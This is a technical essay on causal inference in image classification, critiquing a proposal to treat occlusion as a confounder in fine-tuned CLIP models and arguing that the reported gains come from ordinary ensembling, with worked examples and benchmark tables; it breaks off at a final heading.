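An accuracy gap between two sets of photographs shows that one set is harder for a model, but not which difference between the sets makes it harder. Suppose two models both score 85% on the easier set and 70% on the harder one, but one model is sensitive only to backgrounds and the other only to differences between the animals, such as pose. Swapping the backgrounds between the sets would distinguish the models, because only the first model's accuracy would change.

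| Photographs | Sensitive to backgrounds | Sensitive to the animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy animals, easy background | 85% | 85% |
| Easy animals, hard background | 70% | 85% |
| Hard animals, easy background | 85% | 70% |
| Hard animals, hard background | 70% | 70% |

CounterAnimal supplies only the top and bottom rows, in which the models are identical. To fill in the middle rows, researchers could cut out the animals and paste them onto both kinds of background. They would need to do the same for the other two rows, so that every image was edited in the same way. The results for real models would probably fall between these extremes, and the effect of a background might depend on how clearly the animal is visible.

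A small gap does not prove robustness either. A model that recognises water ouzels only by the water around them will show no gap between two groups of photographs that both include water.

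## What does P(Y|do(X)) mean for an image, and is occlusion a confounder?

P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of a label Y when someone sets X to a chosen value, whereas P(Y|X) is its probability when X happens to have that value. Pasting an animal onto a new background is one way to set X. Chen and colleagues argue that a confounder distorts P(Y|X), so they want image classifiers to estimate P(Y|do(X)) instead.

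Whether that aim is sensible depends on where the labels come from. If a label records what was in front of the camera, editing the image can't change the label, so P(Y|do(X)) is the same for every image. Partial occlusion, the case that motivates the proposal, is usually not a confounder, because it affects the image but not the label.

### What it means to set a variable

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe the system behind such a graph as a set of equations, one for each variable. For photographs in which the setting (outdoors or studio) affects both the presence of grass and an annotator's answer, the equations are

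setting = f₁(u₁)
grass = f₂(setting, u₂)
answer = f₃(grass, setting, u₃)

The u terms stand for everything the graph leaves out, and here they are independent of one another. Applying do(grass = 1) replaces the second equation with "grass = 1" and leaves the others unchanged. This removes the arrow from setting to grass. P(answer|do(grass = 1)) is the distribution of the answer in the altered system.

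In the original system, grass and the answer are correlated for two reasons. Grass may affect the answer directly, and the setting affects both. The route grass ← setting → answer is a backdoor path, meaning a path that begins with an arrow pointing into the variable one wants to set. It adds correlation but is no part of the effect. If C is a variable that blocks every backdoor path, the backdoor formula gives the effect from ordinary data:

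P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c)

The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum with different weights, P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c|x). It weights each value of C by how common that value is among the cases with x, while P(y|do(x)) weights it by how common it is overall.

The formula requires that C not be an effect of X. Every value of C must also sometimes occur together with x, or P(y|x,c) is undefined. Adjusting for every available variable is not safe, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables creates a correlation between them that was not there before. For example, two fair coins are independent, but among the tosses with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other.

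### Dogs, grass and a change of setting

Suppose annotators look at small, blurry photographs of pets and say whether each shows a dog. People photograph dogs outdoors more often than they do cats, and grass makes the annotators slightly more likely to answer "dog". Some studios have artificial turf. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Share of photographs | Share with grass | Answer "dog", with grass | Answer "dog", without grass |
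| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoors | 50% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Studio | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Outdoor photographs make up 90% of those with grass, so

P(dog|grass) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

If someone put grass into every photograph, half of the photographs with grass would come from a studio:

P(dog|do(grass)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same calculations for photographs without grass give 0.44 and 0.60. Grass therefore raises the chance of the answer "dog" by 0.10, while simply comparing photographs with and without grass would give a difference of 0.42.

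The case for using P(Y|do(X)) in a classifier is that it can stay the same when P(Y|X) changes. In this example, that depends on what changes:

| Change | P(dog given grass) | P(dog given do(grass)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Grass in 10% of outdoor photographs and 90% of studio ones | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Outdoor photographs fall to 20% of the total | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Reversing the link between grass and setting doesn't change the causal value, because the formula doesn't use that link, but changing how common each setting is does. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, doctors can average the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. Here, the same weighting gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5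 = 0.58, but it requires knowing the new share of outdoor photographs.

A stable probability can still be inaccurate. Before the link is reversed, a prediction of 0.70 is 0.16 too low for photographs with grass. After the reversal, annotators answer "dog" for 54% of these photographs, so the same prediction is 0.16 too high. A model that kept predicting 0.86 would be exactly right before the reversal and 0.32 too high after it. The causal value is thus a compromise that limits the largest error. A classifier that only has to pick the likelier answer would output "dog" in every case.

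Looking at the setting and predicting 0.9 outdoors and 0.5 in a studio would be better still, since that is right in all three rows. When X is a whole image, though, the formula needs the probability of "dog" for a given picture of a garden if that same picture had come from a studio. No data can supply that probability, because a photograph usually shows its setting.

### Data that fit three different effects

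If nobody recorded the setting, we know only that annotators answer "dog" for 86% of photographs with grass and 44% of those without, and several causal explanations fit those figures.

- Grass alone sways the annotators. Then P(dog|do(grass)) is 0.86.
- Setting and grass both matter, as in the example. Then it is 0.70.
- Grass has no effect, and some hidden factor that always accompanies it explains the whole difference. Then adding grass changes nothing, and the value is the overall share of "dog" answers, 0.65.

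Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal quantity identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and produces the same data gives it the same value. The effect of grass on the answers is not identifiable from data on grass and answers alone, even with more photographs. Identifying it requires a record of the setting, an experiment that adds grass, or further assumptions about the graph, such as those behind front-door adjustment, which works through an intermediate variable.

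### Does the object cause the image, or the image the label?

Grass is a cue that someone could add to a photograph. In the proposals for classifiers, X is the whole image, and researchers disagree about whether the causal arrow should run from image to label or from label to image.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a handwritten digit in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the class causes the image. Predicting the class from the image means inferring a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. If image recognition is like this, P(Y|do(X)) has no use in a classifier. Setting the pixels removes the only arrow between the class and the image, so P(Y|do(X)) = P(Y). In a collection where 30% of the animals are dogs, P(Y = dog|do(X)) would be 30% for every picture, including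 a clear photo of a poodle.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents the opposite view in a dialogue between two students. One argues that most image classification is causal because people chose the labels after looking at the pixels, so P(Y|X) should be the same everywhere if the annotators are consistent. The other student gives the exception of an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) offer a practical test in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. An image is a cause of its label if editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. By this test, an image of a tumour is a cause of the outline a radiologist draws on it, but not of a laboratory result. The answer can vary even for the same kind of image. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on a photograph of a mole is an effect of the photograph, whereas the biopsy result indicates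 the disease that caused the mole's appearance.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a third arrangement, in which hidden features of the world cause both the image and the label. This is the strongest general argument for a common cause, and it fits CLIP's training data well. The person who wrote "our dog at the beach" was probably there, and would have written the same caption if a windbreak had hidden the dog's head. But if no arrow runs from image to label, P(Y|do(X)) again equals P(Y), because editing the photograph doesn't change what the caption writer knows.

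There is some indirect evidence on whether images cause labels or labels cause images. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Under this assumption, extra unlabelled images can't improve an estimate of P(Y|X) if images cause labels, but may do so if labels cause images. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* says the second, "anticausal" view is supported by the many experiments in which unlabelled images improved classification. This support is weak, since Castro and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can also stabilise an imperfect model when the image causes the label.

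For P(Y|do(X)), it matters less which view is right in general than what determined the labels in a given dataset:

| What determines the label | Example | P(Y given do(X)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object, which also causes the image | Biopsy result, intended digit | P(Y), the same for every image |
| The scene, which also causes the image | Caption by someone who was there | P(Y), the same for every image |
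| The image alone | Answer of an annotator who sees only the picture | Equal to P(Y given X) |
| The image and other facts about the object | Report by a radiologist who has also seen blood tests | Can differ from both |

The last row is the only case where P(Y|do(X)) can both differ from the ordinary conditional probability and depend on the individual image. Castro and colleagues raise this case, noting that a radiologist's report may rest on test results that matter more than the scan.

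### The argument for transporting the causal effect

*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-developed case for P(Y|do(X)) in object recognition. It models the image as a cause of the label, to represent a person labelling the image. A hidden "concept vector" U, which holds features such as flippers or wings, directly influences both the image and the label. Nuisance factors such as the background directly influence only the image. The process that makes images may change between training and test, so that waterbirds appear on land instead of water, but the labelling process and the distribution of U stay the same.

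They prove from this graph that P(Y|X) does not carry over to the new images but P(Y|do(X)) does, because setting the image removes every arrow into it, including the influence of the change. They also prove that images and labels alone are not enough to calculate P(Y|do(X)). Their estimator therefore relies on added assumptions about how an image divides into causal and spurious factors.

The proofs are sound for that graph, but the graph needs an arrow from the hidden concepts to the label that bypasses the image. An annotator who sees only the picture knows only what it shows about this particular bird. General knowledge of what waterbirds look like is the same for every photograph, so it adds nothing about this one. Without that arrow, P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) are equal, and a classifier that learned P(Y|X) perfectly would have no confounding to correct. The assumption that U keeps its distribution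 is also strong. In the grass example, the 20% row breaks the corresponding assumption, and the causal value moved from 0.70 to 0.58.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, avoid the do-operator but keep the underlying idea. In their model, the label depends only on a causal feature of the image, g(X), such as the shape of a horse or camel, and on independent noise. They prove that the best predictor based on g(X) also has the lowest possible worst-case error over all the distributions this model allows. This is a good argument for ignoring backgrounds such as grass and sand, but it helps less with occlusion, because a tree in front of the camel changes the visible shape and therefore g(X).

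### One letter for two things

In Chen and colleagues' graph, X is the unbalanced dataset, C is the incomplete semantic factor and Y is the distribution of predicted labels. They define a confounder in the standard way, as a variable that influences both X and Y. They argue that C influences X because the parts of an object make up its image, and that C influences Y because a model's predictions depend on its preference for certain parts, such as heads for OpenCLIP and bodies for MetaCLIP.

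The dog's head and OpenCLIP's preference for heads are different variables, since the first is part of the dog and the second is a property of the network's weights. The head affects the prediction only through the image (head → image → prediction), so this path is part of the image's effect, not a backdoor path around it. OpenCLIP's preference for heads also affects the prediction, but it has no influence on what a dog looks like in a test photograph.

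Making Y the model's own answer also removes the problem that P(Y|do(X)) was supposed to solve. A trained network computes its answer from the pixels. It gives the same answer to a picture whether someone chose the picture or came across it, so for any one network P(Y|do(X)) = P(Y|X). Confounding could arise only if the choice of network depended on the picture. (Chen and colleagues let three pre-trained models stand for three values of C, but each of them receives every picture.)

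On a more charitable reading, the common cause is how people take photographs. People who photograph dogs may favour the head, and this habit would affect a model's weights, through the web images used in pre-training, as well as the images later used for fine-tuning. This is plausible, and it could explain why fine-tuning fails to correct a preference. But it concerns how the model got its weights, and the label of a given photograph would still depend only on what the photograph shows.

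### Is occlusion a common cause of image and label?

When a hedge hides a dog's head, the image changes but the animal is still a dog. Castro and colleagues make a similar distinction for medical scans, between the patient's real anatomy and the image, which is an imperfect measurement of it. They use the term acquisition shift for a change in how the anatomy produces the image. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise defines it as a change in the function that maps the hidden reality to the image. Their examples are scanners and imaging protocols, but an obstruction in front of the lens also changes how the scene produces the image.

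A short calculation shows what happens when occlusion becomes more common. Let m be the pattern of hidden parts and v whatever remains visible. If each pattern is equally common in every class, Bayes' rule gives

P(y|v,m) = P(y) P(v|y,m) / Σₖ P(k) P(v|k,m)

where k runs over the classes. The frequency of m has cancelled out. An ideal classifier should therefore give the same answer to a particular half-hidden dog whether such pictures make up 2% or 40% of the total. Only P(X) has changed, which researchers call covariate shift.

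Real classifiers can still fail under such a shift. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even when P(Y|X) stays the same, learning from finite data may produce a simple function that fits well where the training images are dense and poorly elsewhere. Suppose a classifier recognises every animal whose head is visible and gets all the others wrong. If the head is hidden in 2% of the training images and 40% of the test images, the classifier's accuracy falls from 98% in training to 60% in testing. This matches the failure that Chen and colleagues describe, in which one part is enough to separate the classes in training, and it involves no common cause.

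Occlusion can still become linked to the label. Imagine wildlife cameras at two kinds of site, each supplying half of the photographs.

| Site | Leopards | Zebras | Photographs in which branches hide the head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Grassland | 20% | 80% | 10% |

If the branches hide the heads of leopards and zebras equally often within each site, 71% of the animals with hidden heads are leopards, compared with 50% of all the animals. A classifier could learn to treat a hidden head as evidence for "leopard" and then fail in a zoo.

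Even here, the confounder is the site. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, distinguish the two roles using the example of retinal photographs from different clinics. Room lighting affects the photograph but not the disease. If staff tend to leave the light on for patients with worse eyesight, lighting and disease become associated. Wang and Veitch call lighting a spurious factor of variation and use "confounder" only for the hidden common cause that links lighting to the label. In the wildlife example, the branches are the spurious factor and the site is the common cause.

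They also show that different causal graphs leave different quantities stable. In the retina example, where the disease causes the image, the stable quantity is the distribution of the unaffected image features given the disease, rather than the probability of the disease given the features. Choosing what a model should hold constant therefore requires knowing the graph.

Under their definition, a feature is invariant if it would have had the same value under any setting of the spurious factor. For example, "the blood vessels are damaged" can stay true under any reasonable lighting. When the spurious factor is occlusion, "the dog's head is visible" isn't invariant if a hedge may hide the head, but "a dog's head or a dog's body is visible" can be, provided that at least one of them always remains in view. The goal would then be a model that can recognize the dog from either part. If an obstruction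 can hide the whole dog, no useful feature is invariant.

Occlusion and label can also become associated because of the way people select images. Castro and colleagues note that if inclusion in a dataset depends on both the image and the label, the two can become spuriously associated without any common cause. LAION's filter works roughly this way, because it kept pairs only if OpenAI's CLIP scored the image and text as a match. Suppose that dogs and yaks are equally numerous and have hidden heads equally often, but the filter keeps 80% of the hidden-head dogs and 20% of the hidden-head yaks. Among the remaining pictures with hidden heads, 80% then show dogs. A filter that fails more often on rare animals would have this kind of effect. Since the association has no common cause, averaging over one would not remove it.

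Finally, an obstruction may mislead the person who labels the picture. The obstruction then affects the label through the image, so the labeling error is part of the image's effect on the label, and estimating P(Y|do(X)) would reproduce the error.

### What the generated heads and tails show

Chen and colleagues present their experiment with generated pictures as direct proof that the incomplete semantic factor is a confounder. They trained one network on 90 pictures of heads and 10 of the other part (a vehicle's rear or an animal's body) per class, and another on equal numbers of each. The first network did worse on a balanced test than on a 90:10 one, but the second did not. They interpret the second network as estimating P(Y|do(X)) and the first as estimating P(Y|X), and attribute the difference to a confounder.

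But the mixture is the same in all six classes. In the 90:10 set, 60 of the 600 pictures show a rear or a body, and 10 of those 60 show dogs. The chance that a picture without a head shows a dog is therefore one in six, the same as for any picture in the set. The visible part and the label are independent, so the part can't create a false correlation between image and label.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, provide a way to tell the possibilities apart. They split an image into core features, which define the class, and an attribute a, such as the background. By Bayes' rule,

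P(y|core,a) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y,core) / P(a|core)] × P(y)

The middle factor measures whether the attribute favours a class. Grass that accompanies cows makes it larger than 1 for "cow", which is a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues treat a different problem, attribute imbalance, as one in which some attribute is simply much rarer than others in training but not at test time. The generated pictures are a case of imbalance. If one compares only how often each part occurs, the factor for "dog" is 0.9/0.9 for heads and 0.1/0.1 for bodies, or 1 both times. (The fit is not perfect, because the part on show also determines which core features are visible.)

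*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) draws the same distinction and adds that a spurious attribute is causally irrelevant to the class. A dog's body isn't spurious by that condition either, since it is real evidence that the animal is a dog.

Arithmetic accounts for the drop. If a network gets a share h of the head pictures right and a share r of the others, its accuracy is 0.9h + 0.1r on the 90:10 test and 0.5h + 0.5r on the balanced one, a difference of 0.4(h − r). If h is 90% and r is 60%, accuracy falls from 87% to 75%. Any network that has learned rears and bodies less well than heads, because it saw fewer examples of them, will show such a drop.

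The experiment does show that the mixture of parts in training affects a network's answers, which is the claim that Chen and colleagues set out to support with it. It doesn't show that anything influences both the image and the label. For that, the mixture would have to differ between classes. A comparison of dogs and cats could separate the two explanations:

| Training set | Dogs, heads to bodies | Cats, heads to bodies | Share of body pictures that show dogs |
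| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 50% |
| Bodies rare in both classes | 90 : 10 | 90 : 10 | 50% |
| Bodies linked to cats | 90 : 10 | 10 : 90 | 10% |

The last two sets contain the same number of dog bodies. If a network trained on the linked set misclassifies more dog bodies as cats than one trained on the set where bodies are rare in both classes, a shortage of dog bodies can't explain the difference. A further check would be to train on 900 heads and 100 bodies per class, which keeps the 90:10 mixture but supplies ten times as many bodies. If that removed most of the drop, the drop was mainly due to too few examples.

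The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that existing methods improved accuracy on neglected groups for some kinds of shift but not for others. Real datasets often combine several kinds. They classify Waterbirds as having both a spurious correlation and attribute imbalance, and the smallest of its four combinations of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A method that raises accuracy on that combination may have weakened a false association between bird and background, or it may just have made better use of the 56 examples.

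## Does averaging over pre-trained models remove the confounder?

Chen and colleagues' backdoor adjustment amounts to fine-tuning CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP separately and averaging their predictions. This raises accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points over a single CLIP model on three datasets with very unequal class sizes. But averaging usually raises accuracy, with or without a causal graph, and averaging a single CLIP model's predictions over five crops of each image can produce about half of the gain. The reported experiments therefore don't show that the method removes a confounder.

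### Pre-trained knowledge as a confounder

The idea goes back to Yue, Zhang and colleagues, who treated a network's pre-trained knowledge as the confounder in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020). In few-shot learning, a network pre-trained on some classes must distinguish new classes after training on only a few labelled photographs of each. In their example, most of the training photographs of dogs show yellow grass, so the classifier labels a lion on yellow grass as a dog. They found that a stronger pre-trained network was more accurate on average but less accurate on test images unlike the training images. They attribute this to the stronger network representing grass and colour more robustly than anything it can learn about lions from five photographs.

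In their causal graph, the pre-trained knowledge D influences both the label and the features that the network extracts from an image, so the backdoor formula averages over the values of D. Since each experiment uses only one pre-trained network, they divided its knowledge into parts, or strata, in three ways.

- Feature-wise adjustment splits the network's output channels into equal groups, for example 512 channels into eight groups of 64. It classifies the image from each group separately and averages the answers with equal weights.
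- Class-wise adjustment treats each pre-training class as a stratum. It multiplies the average features of that class by the probability that the image belongs to it, and appends the result to the image's own features. To save computation, Yue and colleagues average these additions first and then make a single prediction.
- Combined adjustment applies the class-wise method and then the feature-wise one.

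The groups of channels don't fit the formula well as strata. A confounder has only one value for each image, such as whether a photograph was taken in a garden or a studio. Every image has all the groups of channels, so averaging over them is not averaging over the values of a common cause. It is closer to a standard way of building an ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are combined), in which each classifier uses only some of the features.

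The method did improve accuracy. On frozen features, combined adjustment raised the accuracy of three simple classifiers by an average of 1.15 points with five photographs per class and 3.58 points with one. The separate results for one photograph per class suggest that the gains have more than one source:

| Adjustment (ResNet-10, miniImageNet) | Linear classifier | Nearest class average |
| --- | --- | --- |
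| None | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Feature-wise | 57.4% | 60.7% |
| Class-wise | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Combined | 60.1% | 62.3% |

For the linear classifier, averaging over groups of channels added only about one point. Class-wise adjustment added about three, even though it makes a single prediction using extra information about the pre-training classes.

If the method worked by removing the influence of grass, the classifier should rely more on the animal. Yue and colleagues checked this with Grad-CAM, measuring how much of the brightest region fell inside a box around the object. For the linear classifier, the share rose from 25.2% to 26.7% with one photograph per class and from 29.0% to 29.9% with five. These small changes on an unreliable measure provide little support for the causal explanation.

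### From a causal graph to an average of three models

Chen and colleagues use different pre-trained models instead of dividing one model into parts. They derive their method from a causal graph with the backdoor path X ← C → Y, where X is the image, Y is the label, and C is the incomplete semantic factor. The graph also contains the path X → B → Y, where B is the "balanced representation" that a network extracts from an image after a correction for unequal class sizes, such as logit adjustment.

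1. Start with the backdoor formula: P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c).
2. Assume that the image affects the label only through B, and that B depends only on the image. Then P(y|x,c) = Σ_b P(y|b,c) P(b|x).
3. Assume that each image has exactly one balanced representation, b(x). Then P(b|x) is 1 for that representation and 0 for all others, which leaves P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|b(x),c) P(c).
4. Assume that C has M equally common values, so P(c) = 1/M. The formula becomes (1/M) Σ_c P(y|b(x),c).
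5. Since nobody can list every incomplete semantic factor, let CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP stand for three values of C. The estimate is then the average of the three fine-tuned models' predictions.

The first four steps follow from the graph and the stated assumptions, but the fifth changes what C means. In the graph, C is part of the image's content, and in the paper's occlusion test C = 0 stands for the dog's head and C = 1 for its body. In the final estimate, C identifies a model instead.

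This change breaks the assumption in step 3, because three models produce three different representations of the same image. It also changes the weights from the frequencies of heads and bodies in photographs, which someone could count, to 1/3, which just reflects the number of models Chen and colleagues chose. Adding a fourth model would therefore change the estimated "causal effect" of the same image.

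More importantly, the adjustment no longer has any effect. Each of the three models receives every image, so the weights P(c|x) in the ordinary probability are 1/3, the same as the weights P(c) in the adjusted one. P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)) are therefore the same average.

Chen and colleagues report a significant difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) on their four dog pictures and present it as direct evidence of confounding. But they appear to compare one model's prediction with the average of three, and these would differ whenever the models disagree.

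The derivation would still fail if C kept its original meaning, because no picture in the data appears with both values of C.

### How much accuracy does the average add?

An estimate can be useful even if its derivation is wrong, so Chen and colleagues' method is still worth comparing with a baseline. The natural one is LIFT, a method for fine-tuning a single CLIP model that Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*. Chen and colleagues take their learning rate, number of training passes and initialisation from LIFT, so their method is close to averaging three LIFT models. The first three columns below use ViT-B/16 models.

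| Dataset | One CLIP (LIFT) | One CLIP, average over five crops | Three models | One larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT | 77.0% | 78.3% | 79.57% | 82.4% |
| Places365-LT | 51.5% | 52.2% | 53.01% | 53.4% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 82.01% | 84.4% |

On iNaturalist 2018, which covers 8,142 species, the three-model average also beats RAC, a method that uses extra training data and scores 80.2%.

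The second column comes from Shi and colleagues' results, but Chen and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. Shi and colleagues enlarge each test image slightly, crop it at the centre and the four corners, and average the five predictions. The crops shift the boundaries between the transformer's patches, so a detail split between two patches in one crop may be whole in another. This achieves 45 to 51% of the three-model gain without changing the pre-trained model. Averaging over five random alterations of each image instead gave 76.7% on ImageNet-LT, slightly less than using a single unaltered image.

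The three-model method compares better on test-time computation. Averaging three models takes three times the computation of one model and gives a larger gain than using five crops, which takes about five times as much. However, it also requires three rounds of fine-tuning. The larger CLIP model, a ViT-L/14, beats the average on every dataset but needs roughly four to five times the computation of a ViT-B/16.

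A better match between pre-training and task can help as much as adding models. *LIFT+* (2025), a faster version of LIFT, reports 81.1% on iNaturalist for one ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled images. With five crops, the model reaches 82.1%, about the same as the three CLIP-type models.

### Do the neglected classes gain most?

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gains on classes with few training images. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on these classes rises from 71.53% with CLIP alone to 74.99% with three models, a larger increase than for common classes. Averaging over five crops produces the same pattern:

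| ImageNet-LT | Over 100 training images | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One CLIP (LIFT) | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| One CLIP, five crops | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| Three models | 82.2% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

Averaging over three models instead of using CLIP alone improves accuracy more on rare classes, mostly because they have more errors to correct. It removes about 10% of the errors on the most common classes, 11% in the middle group and 12% on the rarest. A classifier trained on few examples also varies more by chance, and averaging reduces that variation.

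The method is supposed to correct a bias from pre-training, so a more relevant test is whether it helps classes that seem to have been rare in pre-training. On Places365-LT, the three-model average improved accuracy on these classes by 1.3 to 1.5 points over a single model with logit adjustment. Accuracy over all classes rose by about 1.5 points. The rare classes therefore gained no more than the others, and the 30-point gap between them and the classes favoured by pre-training hardly changed. That gap should have narrowed if the method removed the bias.

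Chen and colleagues also tested the models in pairs. Here are the results for ImageNet-LT's rarest classes, along with the average accuracy of the same models used separately:

| Models | Average accuracy when used separately | Accuracy of the averaged predictions | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP | 71.6% | 73.9% | 2.3 |
| CLIP and MetaCLIP | 72.1% | 74.3% | 2.2 |
| OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | 72.2% | 74.1% | 1.9 |
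| All three | 72.0% | 75.0% | 3.0 |

Ordinary ensembling would produce a pattern much like this. Suppose each model's score is a shared part plus an independent error of typical size. Averaging M models then removes a share 1 − 1/M of the squared independent error, which is half for two models and two thirds for three. Two models should therefore achieve about three quarters of the gain from three. In these results, they achieve 71% on the rarest classes, 72% in the middle group and 75% on the most common. (The rule applies to squared error, not accuracy, so such close agreement is partly luck.)

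The pair with apparently opposite preferences for the dog's head and body, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, gained slightly less than the other pairs. This is only weak evidence against the causal account, because the differences are small and Chen and colleagues observed the opposite preferences in just one class. With visual prompt tuning instead of AdaptFormer, this pair no longer had the smallest gain on the rarest classes.

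None of the three benchmarks varies occlusion. Their test sets contain ordinary photographs that nobody has sorted by which part of the object is visible. Chen and colleagues also show heatmaps in which their method highlights the head and body together. But combining a model that highlights the head with one that highlights the body would produce such a heatmap whether or not C is a confounder.

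### Why would averaging help without a confounder?

Models make different mistakes, so combining their predictions can improve accuracy. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Real models share many of their errors, so they gain less from voting.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers a more specific explanation for why averaging helps under distribution shift. Suppose that in training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur.

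| Score for | Shape and background | Shape and fur | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Camel | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Averaging two models can give the right answer even when each model alone is wrong. Suppose the correct label is "dog". If the reliable cue supports "dog" in both models but their spurious cues support different wrong answers, averaging keeps the reliable cue's influence and halves that of each spurious cue. Lin and colleagues found a substantial number of such cases in real test sets when they averaged the weights of two CLIP models.

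They also analyse a simplified mathematical model with three classes. Suppose each of two models uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no features in common. Each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. At test time, each spurious feature has a 90% chance of being replaced by one that indicates a class picked at random. Counting the possible outcomes gives an accuracy of 86.5% for each model and 97.3% for their average. (The formula that Lin and colleagues give for a single model yields 91.9%, apparently because it omits the cases where all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class. The benefit of averaging is therefore larger than they state.)

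Their experiments show that averaging can help even when the models have the same training data. They trained two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on digits accompanied by 32 coloured patches that each revealed the answer. When the link between patches and digits weakened at test time, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% when averaged. With only one colour cue, both networks learned the same cue and averaging helped little.

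Lin and colleagues say averaging works because the combined model uses more spurious cues, each with less influence. Chen and colleagues describe the same operation in nearly opposite terms, saying it works by removing the influence of a confounder. Lin and colleagues' account needs fewer assumptions, since it requires only that the models depend on different cues.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

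WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combines a CLIP model from before fine-tuning with the same model afterwards. If θ₀ and θ₁ are their weights, the combined model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it needs no extra computation at test time. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, Lin and colleagues give these results:

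| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |

WiSE-FT averages two sets of weights from the same pre-training run, so averaging over different pre-training data can't explain its gain. It would probably not work for combining CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, because these three were trained separately. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging weights may help when the models share part of their training path.

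Averaging a model with an earlier version of itself doesn't always help as much as averaging it with a separately pre-trained model. When Chen and colleagues averaged the corrected predictions of CLIP before and after light fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose only from 77.1% to 77.4%. Adding OpenCLIP or MetaCLIP helped more, so separate pre-training seems to provide useful diversity.

The work on WiSE-FT also shows that when each model gets a weight of 1/M, an overconfident model influences the average more than its accuracy justifies. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the fine-tuned CLIP was right about 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues used fine-tuning methods that reduce overconfidence, which raised average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Some of this increase may have come from better accuracy in the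 fine-tuned model, but rescaling its weights without retraining it gave nearly the same benefit.

### What averaging could do for hidden parts

Averaging could still help with occlusion, even if C is not a confounder. In the invented example from the discussion of hidden parts, model A relies mainly on the dog's head and model B mainly on its body. The table shows the average probability of "dog" for different combinations.

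| Models averaged | Whole dog | Head hidden | Body hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone, or several copies of A | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| B alone | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| One A and one B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Two of A and one B | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

If the answer is "dog" whenever the probability is above 0.5, the average of A and B is right in all three situations, but neither model is on its own. On a test set where a tenth of the dogs have hidden heads and another tenth have hidden bodies, averaging would raise accuracy from 90% to 100%. Averaging could therefore help much more under occlusion than it does on ordinary benchmarks.

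But the average still depends on the head. Hiding the head lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.57, whereas a model that had learned to recognise a dog from either part would stay at 0.95. The result also depends on which models are available. With two models that rely more on heads and one that relies more on bodies, the average fails when the head is hidden, even if all three have the same weight.

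### Which comparison would settle the question?

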